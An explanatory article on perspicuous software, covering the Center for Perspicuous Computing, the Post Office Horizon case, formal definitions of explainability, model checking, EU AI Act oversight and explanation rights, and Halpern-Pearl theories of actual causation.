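# Perspicuous software systems: designing software whose behaviour can be inspected and explained

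## What makes a software system perspicuous

A software system is perspicuous when the people who use, oversee or inspect it can find out what it does and why. The word ordinarily describes clear writing or speech. Computer scientists in Saarbrücken and Dresden gave it this technical sense in 2019, when they founded a research centre on the subject. Most of their work is in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to describe systems and prove things about them. Because a proof helps only people who can read it, they also draw on psychology, law and interface design.

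Horizon, the accounting software of the British Post Office, was not perspicuous. Fujitsu supplied it, and subpostmasters, who run local branches, kept their accounts on it. When the accounts showed more money than the branch held, the subpostmaster had to answer for the shortfall. Between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters of stealing, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, and in June 2026 a parliamentary committee was still pressing the government to settle the remaining compensation claims.

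A group of subpostmasters sued the Post Office, claiming that the Horizon software was unreliable and had led to "unexplained shortfalls and discrepancies" in their accounts (High Court judgment, 2019, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2026). The Post Office replied that the system was robust and very unlikely to be at fault, and it counterclaimed, in part for fraud. The judge sided largely with the subpostmasters. A Post Office board paper lists among the ruling's findings a "material risk" that bugs had caused shortfalls in branches.

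The judge also considered who could have found the causes of shortfalls. A summary of his conclusions in the Post Office files states that the Post Office could request audit data through Fujitsu, including a record of the buttons pressed in a branch, and use it to identify those causes, including bugs. Subpostmasters could trace some kinds of discrepancy from their own reports, but they had no access to much of the data, so those accused of theft often could not get existing records that could have explained the shortfall.

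In *Towards Perspicuity Requirements*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2021) proposed perspicuity as an umbrella term for qualities that engineers already called transparency, traceability, interpretability and explainability, among other names. They argued that these qualities form a distinct class of quality attributes. In requirements engineering, the discipline that settles what a system must do before anyone builds it, a quality attribute such as security or speed concerns how well the system does its work, whereas a function is a task it performs, such as printing a receipt. The classification matters in practice because a client can write a quality attribute into a contract, and a tester can reject a product that lacks it. *Towards Perspicuity Requirements* gives legal, societal and moral grounds for demanding perspicuity, and adds that requirements engineering needs the category for its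 own consistency.

This five-page vision paper argues for a category without measuring anything. The category is also loose, since it includes both traceability, which an auditor can check from documents alone, and understandability, which depends on who is trying to understand the system. A contract that demanded only "perspicuity" would leave both sides unsure what was required.

Researchers were building software that could explain its behaviour before the term "perspicuous software" came into use. William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) generated an advisory program for dosing the heart drug digitalis, recorded the design decisions behind it, and used that record to explain the program's advice. Usability researchers use "perspicuity" differently. In the User Experience Questionnaire, it means how easily people learn to use a product, so a product can score well even if nobody knows why it behaves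 as it does.

### The Center for Perspicuous Computing

Saarland University and TU Dresden run the Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC) with the information security research centre CISPA, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, and experts in Vienna and Freiburg. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main public funder of research, has funded it since January 2019. For the second funding period, which runs from January 2023 to the end of 2026, the centre added what CPEC (2022) called a societal dimension to its agenda. TU Dresden's *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026) reported on 26 November that the DFG has approved about 13 million euros for a third period, from 2027 to 2030. This period is the last because it brings the centre to the twelve-year maximum.

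The programme rests on a diagnosis that has hardly changed since the start. Holger Hermanns, the centre's first spokesperson, gave it in a keynote whose abstract appears in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019). He pointed to the diesel emissions scandal and the fatal crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft, and argued that even experts can hardly give well-founded answers about the exact reasons for an automated decision or about who is responsible for a malfunction. He saw the root cause in the design of today's systems, which compute results and pass them on but have no "built-in concepts to explicate their behaviour".

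Taken literally, this is too strong, because programs write logs and print error messages, and Horizon's audit data recorded individual keystrokes. But a log only lists events, and somebody still has to work out which of them mattered. The diagnosis is plausible if it means that systems record events without giving reasons for them, though the centre states this as a premise rather than deriving it from a survey of existing software.

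Software can also be opaque because its maker withholds information, not only because concepts are missing. In Saarland Informatics Campus' *Collaborative Research Center on Perspicuous Computing receives another double-digit million amount*, Hermanns says that people call software a "black box" partly because its contents are the manufacturer's intellectual property. In the diesel case, for example, some people at the manufacturers knew quite well what the engine software did, but regulators and drivers did not. In such cases, better mathematics of behaviour helps outsiders only if they can get access to the system or test it without the maker's help.

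The centre divides its work by when someone needs to understand the system. At design time, engineers ask what it could do under conditions it has not met. At run time, an operator or user asks what it is doing and whether to step in, which raises the question of human oversight. Inspection time comes when someone wants to improve the system or after a malfunction, which is when Horizon's victims needed answers. The people asking at this stage are investigators, engineers or courts.

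*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes backward analysis, which looks for the causes of an effect that has already occurred, from forward analysis, which examines what power an event or component has over the outcome across all the ways things might go. Backward analysis tends to suit inspection time and forward analysis design time, though the paper describes this match as loose.

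### From explication to explanation

The centre distinguishes explications from explanations. An explication is a mathematical object that accounts for a system's behaviour, such as a cause, a proof or a decision tree. An explanation is information that helps a particular group of people understand a particular aspect of the system. According to DFG's *TRR 248*, the funder's record of the project, formal methods are to produce the explications, and research on human-computer interaction, visualisation and language processing is to turn them into explanations. The centre's organisation reflects this distinction. Of the three project groups listed in CPEC's *Research*, one analyses systems and derives explications, one develops ways of constructing perspicuous systems, and one works on explanation and interaction with people.

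The separation matters because an explication can be correct and still explain nothing to the person who asked. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, illustrate this with a car's navigation system. Its quickest route home leaves the freeway for a road with a lower speed limit and rejoins the freeway at the next opportunity, and the driver wonders why. The system has received a message about an accident on the freeway through the Traffic Message Channel, a data service for traffic news. An engineer could find the answer in the message log, but the log is too long and technical for the average driver. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident would serve the driver better.

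The log and the symbol contain the same relevant information in different representations. Bohlender and Köhl base their definition on this distinction between information and its representation. A representation E of some information explains a matter X to a group G if and only if any representative member of G who processes E comes to understand X. A representative member has the background knowledge and abilities typical of the group, so the map symbol still counts as an explanation even if one driver cannot read maps.

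By their definition, a system S is explainable by some means M, about a matter X, to a group G, if and only if M can produce such an E. Something or someone must be able to produce the explanation, so one that exists only in theory is not enough. The means may be another program or a human expert, and the authors also count an ordinary user manual, which engineers write at design time. If S is its own means, it is self-explainable.

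On this account, a claim that a system is explainable is incomplete until one specifies what can be explained, to whom and by what means. With Fujitsu's audit data, the Post Office could determine the causes of Horizon shortfalls, at least in part, but subpostmasters were much less able to do so. A single verdict on whether Horizon was explainable would hide the difference that mattered in court.

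The definition also implies that an explanation can fail in several ways without saying anything false. The recipient may be unable to perceive it, as when a deaf driver gets a spoken message. They may have too little time to take it in, as is usual when driving. Or it may answer a different question from the one they meant, because people usually ask in everyday language, which can be ambiguous. For example, "why does the route leave the freeway?" can be about the accident or about how the system weighs speed against distance.

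A false explanation may completely satisfy its audience. Bohlender and Köhl therefore require a faithful explanation to carry real information about the system, and insist that understanding is more than feeling that one has understood. One test they consider is whether an engineer can find and repair a bug after reading the explanation. They acknowledge a weakness in this test, since giving her the repair would enable her to fix the bug but might teach her nothing about it.

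Bohlender and Köhl accept that this account defines "explanation" in terms of "understanding", which it leaves unexplained. They deny that this is a fault, since psychologists and cognitive scientists study understanding and can say what it amounts to for a given group. That seems right, but it limits what the field can prove with the formal methods it grew out of. If an explanation is whatever makes its readers understand, then no theorem about the software can establish that it is explainable to users, and someone has to test it with people.

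### A formal model in miniature

Explications start from a formal model, which describes a system as states and the possible steps between them. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) uses a small model of an arbiter, a component that decides who may use a shared resource, such as a printer or a data line. This arbiter serves two users and is biased towards user 1. It grants every request from user 1, but it grants requests from user 2 only until user 1 makes a first request, and never after that.

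Two states are enough to express these rules. A state is everything about the past that affects what the system will do next, which here is only whether user 1 has ever asked. The state is Open if user 1 has not yet asked and Closed if they have. The arbiter starts in Open.

| State | Who asks | Who gets the grant | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | nobody | nobody | Open |
| Open | user 2 alone | user 2 | Open |
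| Open | user 1, with or without user 2 | user 1 | Closed |
| Closed | user 1, with or without user 2 | user 1 | Closed |
| Closed | user 2 alone, or nobody | nobody | Closed |

The users' requests, r1 and r2, are the inputs, and the grants, g1 and g2, are the outputs. A trace lists the inputs and outputs of one run step by step. In one trace of the arbiter, user 2 requests and receives the grant at step 0, user 1 does the same at step 1, and from step 2 on user 2 keeps requesting forever but never receives another grant. Traces in this theory never end, because an arbiter, like a traffic light or an operating system, produces no final result.

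A specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. Engineers often write it in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. "Eventually g2", written ◇g2, is true of a trace if user 2 gets a grant at some step. "Always g2", written □g2, is true if user 2 gets one at every step. Each operator can be defined using the other, since something always holds exactly when it does not eventually fail. They can also be combined with ordinary logical operators, so □(r1 → g1) means that whenever user 1 asks, user 1 gets the grant in the same step. A system meets a specification only if all its traces do.

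The arbiter has infinitely many traces, so nobody can check them one at a time. Model checking instead searches its finitely many states. The model checker translates the negation of the specification into a second machine that accepts exactly the traces that violate the specification. It runs this machine in step with the model and looks for a trace that both allow. If there is one, there is also one that ends in a repeating loop, which can be written down in full even though the trace goes on forever.

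If the search finds nothing, the specification holds, and the model checker can support this result with a certificate, which is evidence that others can check without trusting the model checker. One common certificate is an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. For example, the specification □(r1 → □¬g2) requires that from the moment user 1 asks, user 2 never gets a grant. A suitable invariant is "if user 1 has asked before, the state is Closed". It holds at the start because nobody has asked yet. Every row of the table preserves it because a request by user 1 always leads to Closed and no row leads out of Closed. It implies the specification because user 2 gets no grant in Closed or in the step in which user 1 first asks. A reader can check this argument in a minute, and a simple program can do the same for a large system.

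If the specification fails, the checker returns a counterexample, a trace on which it fails. For ◇g2, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe give the trace in which both users ask at every step and user 1 gets every grant. (A trace in which nobody ever asks violates ◇g2 as well, which suggests that the specification is badly put. The fairer demand is □(r2 → ◇g2), that every request of user 2 eventually leads to a grant, and the trace with two busy users refutes that too.)

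Suppose an engineer has only this counterexample and wants to repair the arbiter. User 1's request at step 0 locks user 2 out, regardless of what user 1 does afterwards. But because user 1 asks at every step and gets every grant, the engineer could naturally conclude that the repeated requests crowd user 2 out, and limit how often user 1 may ask, which would not fix the problem. The trace contains infinitely many events, and nothing marks the request at step 0 as the decisive one. To identify it, the engineer has to compare the trace with runs that did not happen, such as one in which user 1 asks once and then stays silent, and one in which user 1 never asks. Theories of causation define this comparison precisely.

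According to Baier and colleagues, model checking provides justified knowledge *that* a system meets or violates its specification, but usually no understanding of *why*. In their view, both certificates and counterexamples give only a rudimentary understanding of why a system works as it does.

In the seminar report that Greenyer and colleagues edited, however, Bohlender lists proofs and counterexamples as explanations for developers. They are produced by his method for checking industrial controllers that may restart after a power cut. If a controller that drills holes in workpieces loses the drill's position on a restart, the drill may move unexpectedly and injure someone. By the definition he and Köhl propose, whether these proofs and counterexamples count as explanations depends on the developers. Anyone who can see the arbiter's whole table can quickly work out the reason from the counterexample.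 But a controller with millions of states has no such table to look at, and the counterexample alone is probably not enough.

The arbiter's behaviour involves no chance and no choices, whereas a delivery robot on a slippery floor has to deal with both. A Markov decision process is a formal model in which each state offers a choice of actions, and each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the system got there. A controller, also called a policy or strategy, is the rule that picks the action in each state. Once the controller is fixed, only chance remains, and one can calculate the probability that a run meets the specification.

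## What surveys and laws say about who needs explanations

Bohlender and Köhl define explainability relative to a group of people, so engineers have to know which groups want explanations of a system, and what for. For *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021), Langer, Oster and colleagues searched the research literature by term and found more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that present explainability as indispensable for some goal. They extracted 29 "desiderata", their term for people's interests, needs and demands regarding a system, and assigned them to five classes of stakeholder.

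Users work with a system or act on its recommendations, as doctors, judges and loan officers do. Developers design and build it. Affected parties, such as patients, job applicants and defendants, are subject to the resulting decisions. Deployers choose where to use a system, like a hospital manager who introduces a diagnosis program. Regulators set the legal and ethical rules and oversee everyone else. One person can belong to several classes, as subpostmasters did when they were both users of Horizon and affected parties.

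Langer and colleagues discuss two wishes for each class. Their literature table also separates publications that merely assert that explainability serves a wish from those that investigated it empirically. Counting its entries gives these figures:

| Class | Wish | Publications that assert it | Publications that tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | usability | 13 | 0 |
| Users | appropriate trust | 67 | 11 |
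| Developers | verification | 13 | 0 |
| Developers | performance | 18 | 3 |
| Affected parties | fairness | 31 | 3 |
| Affected parties | morality | 16 | 0 |
| Deployers | acceptance | 27 | 2 |
| Deployers | legal compliance | 35 | 0 |
| Regulators | trustworthiness | 13 | 0 |
| Regulators | accountability | 23 | 2 |

Only 21 of these 277 entries are based on a test, and a publication counts once for each wish it mentions. Of the 11 tests for trust, by far the most popular wish, only two found supporting evidence, while three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. Verification, or checking that a system does what it should, is the wish closest to formal methods, but none of the 13 publications that mention it tested whether explanations help. These counts include no publications after 2021.

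It is even less certain who holds which wish. Where a publication did not say, Langer and colleagues assigned the wish to a group themselves, mostly by common sense, as they acknowledge. The list therefore records what researchers believe people want. Asking people directly would be better, but their answers would not show what helps them. A loan officer may ask for explanations and like them but keep making the same mistakes, and only an experiment that measures her decisions can reveal this.

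Not every wish for an explanation deserves to be satisfied. A job applicant may want to know why she scored badly on a selection test, but the answer could help later applicants game it. Different classes of stakeholder also have conflicting wishes. A deployer wants users to accept the system, but users need to know when to reject its advice.

### From information to a satisfied wish

Langer and colleagues break such claims into three steps to make them testable. An explanation method provides information about the system. A person who engages with this information comes to understand the system better, and her understanding affects how far her wish is satisfied. The context influences the last two steps, since the same information may help a doctor at her desk but be useless to her in an emergency.

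An explanation may fail at any of three points in the chain. The method may have produced the wrong information, the reader may have misunderstood it, or she may have needed something other than understanding. Researchers can check whether readers understood by asking them to describe how the system works or to predict its output for a new case. These tasks also reveal which people wrongly believe they understand.

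A person's wish for a system to be fair, for example, can be satisfied in two senses. It is substantially satisfied if the system is fair, and epistemically satisfied if the person can tell whether it is. Explanations can always contribute to epistemic satisfaction, but they often do little for substantial satisfaction. A regulator who understands a biased system knows that it is biased, but someone still has to repair it. In the Horizon case, a good explanation of a shortfall would not have removed the bug, but it could have given a subpostmaster a defence.

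Langer and colleagues hold that explanations satisfy people's wishes in general by helping them understand the system. That is plausible for fairness and verification, but doubtful for acceptance. A deployer who wants staff to stop objecting may succeed with a reassuring message that teaches them nothing. So a finding that explanations increased acceptance does not show that anyone understood the system.

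### When an explanation is welcome

*Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) argues that the need for explanation arises when a system's behaviour does not match what the user expects. It distinguishes four occasions. In training, end users learn how a system works in general, for instance from a manual. In validation, experts examine the general behaviour of a model, and in debugging they trace a particular error. In interaction, an end user needs an explanation of something puzzling the system has just done, while it is still running.

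These examples of interaction come from a smart home. Bob switches on the dishwasher at 7 pm and nothing happens, because he once set a rule to save electricity at peak times. He tries to raise the blinds, but the system keeps them down because Alice is watching a film with a projector. Alice's coffee machine does not start because it has run out of beans. Her printer keeps using A3 paper because of a setting on her own phone. All four look like malfunctions to the user, but they call for different explanations. Bob needs to hear about the rule he forgot, whereas Alice mainly needs to know what to do next.

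Sadeghi and colleagues propose that the need for an explanation grows with the complexity and cost of an action and shrinks as the action becomes familiar. A grower whose system recommends lowering the temperature in a greenhouse full of seedlings will want reasons, while someone who gets a film recommendation may not care. Sadeghi and colleagues want systems to account for these factors to avoid flooding users with unnecessary explanations.

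This is sensible, but they derived it from earlier papers and typical smart-home scenarios rather than from a survey of users. It also doesn't specify when to explain. When a car brakes hard to avoid a collision, the action is complex, costly and rare, so the need for an explanation should be high, but the driver has no attention to spare. An explanation after the car has stopped would be better.

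Explanations have other drawbacks besides interruption. In *Explainable software systems*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022) combined a literature review with workshops to study how explainability interacts with other qualities of software. They warn that people often overlook its negative effects. They link it to privacy, among other qualities, and the two could conflict in the case of Bob's blinds, where the system can explain its refusal only by telling him what Alice is doing. This hardly matters at home, but it might in a shared office.

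Engineers have long used catalogues of such interactions to spot conflicts early. According to Chazette and colleagues, an earlier review found 102 catalogues covering 86 qualities, but explainability was not one of those qualities, so they compiled a catalogue for it. A design team can use it as a reminder that an explanation may have drawbacks, but still has to find out how much its own users would mind them.

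### What the EU AI Act demands

The EU AI Act of 2024 turns some of these wishes into legal duties. Its most detailed requirements concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, while Annex I refers to products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

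Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor the system in use. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, and to supply instructions covering their capabilities and limits. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (*Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

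Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives a right to the person affected by a decision. According to Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* lists the exceptions, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

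| Article | Whom it serves | One decision or the whole system? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | deployers, providers and investigators | neither: it demands a record, not an explanation | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 13, information | deployers | mainly the whole system, but also how to read its output | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14, oversight | the overseer, and through her the people at risk | both | December 2027 or August 2028 |
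| 86, explanation | affected parties | one decision | August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, set the later dates. It postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12 to 14, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. For machinery, the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

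The amendment did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* likewise notes that the deferral covers only Chapter III. Going by the text, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 may have little effect for now. It covers "high-risk" systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed sections, so a deployer could argue that no system has that status yet. Under the transitional rule, the Act binds operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if the design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this would let a private lender refuse explanations for as long as it kept an older system unchanged.

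The staggered dates also mean that a deployer may have to give an applicant an explanation before the provider has to give the deployer the information needed for it. The Post Office similarly depended on Fujitsu for the data that could explain a shortfall.

Applicants can also turn to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. But *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* (Langer, Baum and colleagues, 2021) interprets Article 22 of the GDPR to mean that the special rules for automated decisions do not apply if a human checks the output for correctness and plausibility. Article 86 has no such condition, since it covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of an output. It could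 therefore help the many applicants whose cases a clerk reviews.

How much it helps will depend on what counts as a main element of a decision. A bank could say that it considered income and payment history, but that wouldn't tell a rejected applicant which of the two counted against her or whether the figures were right. The European consumer organisation BEUC goes further in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), demanding explanations that enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

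Probably none of this would have helped the subpostmasters. The Act covers expert systems as well as machine learning, but its definition of AI is unlikely to include an accounting program that only carries out rules written by people.

### What an overseer needs

Article 14 demands effective oversight without defining it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from its purpose, which is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

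- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

Oversight can fail on any one of them. A stop button may be broken. Someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles may get bored and stop paying attention. A racist who supervises a university admission system may understand it perfectly and still overrule its high rankings for applicants of colour.

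Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, though they caution that legal definitions differ. This gives perspicuity a moral importance that the list of wishes does not show. An organisation that puts someone in charge of a system she cannot understand makes her answerable for harm she has no means to prevent.

Perspicuity mainly supplies epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues examine 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, five of which are features of the technical design. Of the conditions for oversight, the system's understandability contributes only to epistemic access. None of the five technical features contributes to self-control or fitting intentions, which depend on factors such as training, motivation and the design of the job. Epistemic access depends on 14 of the 16 factors, including exhaustion and time pressure, so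 an overseer with excellent explanations can still miss a problem. These assignments are reasoned judgements, and Sterz and colleagues call for empirical research to check some of them.

Formal methods can also contribute a little to causal power. A stop button should satisfy the specification □(stop → ◇halted): whenever someone presses it, the system eventually halts. A model checker can find out whether the design meets this. It cannot give the overseer a button that the designers left out, but it can show that the one she has does nothing in certain states. (A real specification would also set a time limit.)

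Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits and interpret its output correctly, which corresponds to epistemic access. Overseers must also be able to disregard an output or stop the system, which requires causal power and self-control. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list mentions understanding the output but not the input. A doctor who can interpret a diagnosis score may still fail to notice that the system received the wrong patient's blood values.

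Their own definition also leaves courts with a problem. It requires "sufficient" causal power and knowledge, and they defend this vagueness because a factory robot and an admission system call for different levels. That is fair, but a judge has to decide whether a particular overseer had enough, and they don't explain how.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns these conditions into a framework for organisations. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science. It separates a task, such as finding a haemorrhage in a head scan, from oversight of the task, which has three layers. A radiologist who corrects a wrong report on one patient provides real-time oversight. A developer who notices that accuracy has drifted over many scans and retrains the system provides systemic oversight. In the third layer, a compliance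 officer enforces laws and contracts. The radiologist needs an explanation of one output, while the developer needs an explanation of a pattern that is visible only across many outputs.

Monitoring succeeds only if relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. In the Horizon case, the audit data was not available to subpostmasters. Formal models and logs mainly improve availability, while noticing and interpreting depend more on interfaces and training. Gaube and colleagues warn that explanations do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention.

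They also define effectiveness differently from the four conditions, judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which an organisation could in principle measure. So far they have tried the framework only as a template to fill in, for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The hiring example usefully showed that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other, but the exercise did not measure whether using the framework reduced harm.

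### Auditing the explanations

Buyers and regulators can hardly tell in advance whether a system will be understandable. Users find out after working with it, and regulators may find out only when nobody can reconstruct what caused an accident. Langer and colleagues therefore propose in their paper on auditing that auditors examine explainability and certify systems that meet a standard. The law could make such audits compulsory or reward companies that pass them.

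They want auditors to take four perspectives. From the technical perspective, the auditor asks whether the system can provide explanations, whether these describe its decision process truthfully, whether they adapt to different people, and whether the maker has justified any trade-off against accuracy. From the psychological perspective, the auditor asks whether people understand the explanations, can access them easily and get what their situation calls for. The auditor also checks whether the explanations are honest, since a deployer may design them to steer rather than inform users. The legal perspective covers compliance with data protection and other law. From the ethical perspective, the auditor asks whether explanations let people take responsibility, detect discrimination and contest decisions.

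This is more useful in a contract than simply demanding perspicuity, because it splits the demand into questions that different experts can answer. If a system has a formal model, a computer scientist could check whether an explanation is true of the model, and a psychologist could test whether people understand the explanation. A certificate should report the two results separately.

*Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* is a vision paper, however, and it sets no pass marks and describes no procedure for auditors to follow. Its legal criteria are also too broad. Langer and colleagues write that a system cannot count as explainable if it cannot prove that it complies with the law, and they include data security among the requirements. But a program with weak passwords may explain its decisions well, and failing it on explainability would mislead the buyer about what needs fixing.

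## Theories of what caused a system's behaviour

Suppose somebody tells an auditor that user 2 of the biased arbiter never received a grant because user 1 made a request at step 0. To check this claim against the formal model, the auditor needs a precise definition of "because".

Most definitions start from the counterfactual principle that the effect would not have happened without the cause. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) trace this principle to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lawyers call it the but-for test. The test gives the right answer for the arbiter's run in which both users ask at every step. If user 1 had not asked at step 0, user 2 would have received the grant then.

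The but-for test fails when something else would have produced the same effect. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's stone would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so by the but-for test her throw was not a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause by this test either.

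The but-for test can fail to identify a cause when engineers have deliberately added a backup. If a main controller shuts down a pump a moment before the backup would have done so, neither counts as a cause under the test.

### Halpern and Pearl's conditions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl describe a situation by variables and equations. Exogenous variables stand for background conditions, such as the children's intentions. Every other variable has a structural equation, which computes its value from the values of other variables, and the equations must not run in a circle. In the stone-throwing model, each variable is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

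- ST and BT: Suzy throws, and Billy throws. The background settles both.
- SH = ST: Suzy's stone hits the bottle if she throws.
- BH = BT and not SH: Billy's stone hits the intact bottle if he throws and Suzy's stone does not hit.
- BS = SH or BH: the bottle shatters if either stone hits it.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation, and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting ST to 0 makes SH 0, which makes BH 1. BS therefore remains 1, so the but-for test fails to identify ST as a cause.

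Given a model and a background, X = x is an actual cause of an effect φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both occurred.
- AC2: Some intervention that gives X a different value removes φ, possibly while certain other variables are held at fixed values.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 removes irrelevant additions. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of a forest fire.

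AC2 is the difficult condition. Its three versions differ in what one may do to the other variables. In the original 2001 version, one may give them values they never had, for instance by supposing that Billy does not throw. The bottle then shatters if and only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause. But supposing that Suzy does not throw would make Billy's throw a cause in the same way, so Halpern and Pearl added a sufficiency test. With the suspected cause in place, the effect must still occur under the supposition, even if one resets any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test because the bottle stays whole if Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and BH is reset to its actual value of 0.

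Another example led to the 2005 version. A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot, and C kills a prisoner with his own gun. If we suppose that B shot and C did not, the death depends on A's loading the gun, so the original version wrongly counts A's action as a cause. The 2005 version requires the sufficiency test to hold even when only some of the suppositions are applied. If we suppose only that C did not shoot, B still does not shoot and the prisoner lives, so A's action no longer counts as a cause.

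Halpern simplified the condition in 2015 by allowing other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Billy's stone did not hit the bottle, so one may keep BH at 0. If Suzy then does not throw, nothing hits the bottle, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, since Suzy's stone hits the bottle whatever he does. In symbols, AC2 now requires that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ is true for some alternative value x′ and some set W of other variables with their actual values w. The imagined scenario is physically odd, because Billy's well-aimed stone flies at an intact bottle and does not hit it, but it disables the backup so that one can see the effect of Suzy's throw.

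All three versions count any single event that passes the but-for test as a cause, but they disagree about some other cases. If lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest, the two older versions count each as a cause. In the 2015 version, the lightning and the match together form one cause, and each is only part of it. The 2015 version also avoids a strange result that the older versions give for elections. If candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2, the older versions count only A's voters as causes of the victory. If a third candidate stands and receives no votes, they count B's two voters as causes too, because one can now imagine A's supporters defecting to the third candidate.

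Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. Researchers in this field mostly test definitions against intuitions about short stories. Such tests are weak evidence that a definition suits software, since hardly anyone has intuitions about whether one bit in a controller's four-thousandth state is a cause.

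A program can at least search for actual causes. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026), an algorithm applied to the stone-throwing model returns Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit as actual causes and rejects Billy's throw. The algorithm also identifies BH (Billy's hit) as the variable to hold fixed, without having it specified in advance.

### Coverage and fault localisation

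Baier and colleagues point out that researchers in model checking often used counterfactual reasoning without calling it causal. One example is coverage, where an engineer may want to know which parts of a system mattered when it meets its specification. If a part made no difference, it may be superfluous, or the specification may lack a requirement about it.

To measure coverage, a tool changes the truth value of one proposition, such as "the system gives a grant here", in one state and checks the specification again. If the specification now fails, it covers that state. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) equates coverage with simple counterfactual dependence, so coverage has the same weakness as the but-for test. Suppose a system answers each request with grants in three successive states, although the specification requires only one. Deleting any one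 grant leaves the other two, so the specification still holds and covers none of the three states. The 2016 paper gives an example in which no state is covered, yet all of them are causes.

*What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* connects coverage to Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition of causality. Each state gets a variable that records whether someone has changed its label. A state is a cause if one can change the labels of some set of other states without violating the specification, but changing that state's label as well violates it. In the example with three grants, deleting any two makes the third decisive, so each is a cause. The number of deletions needed also yields a numerical degree of responsibility. Counting each grant as a cause relies on deletions that never happened, so it requires one of the older versions of AC2. Under the 2015 version, the three grants would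 be a single cause with three parts. From either answer, the engineer would learn that the grants back each other up, which coverage alone would not show.

*Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) applies the same idea to fault localisation, to find the parts of a counterexample trace that matter most for the violation. Here the variables record changes to each proposition in each state of the trace. A proposition in a state is a cause if changing it makes the trace satisfy the specification, possibly after other changes that leave the violation in place.

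Computing all these causes exactly can take a lot of computation. An abstract on IBM's page for *Beyond vacuity* (2011) describes an algorithm that approximates them in polynomial time. IBM built the algorithm into its verification platform, RuleBase PE, which displays the approximate causes with every counterexample.

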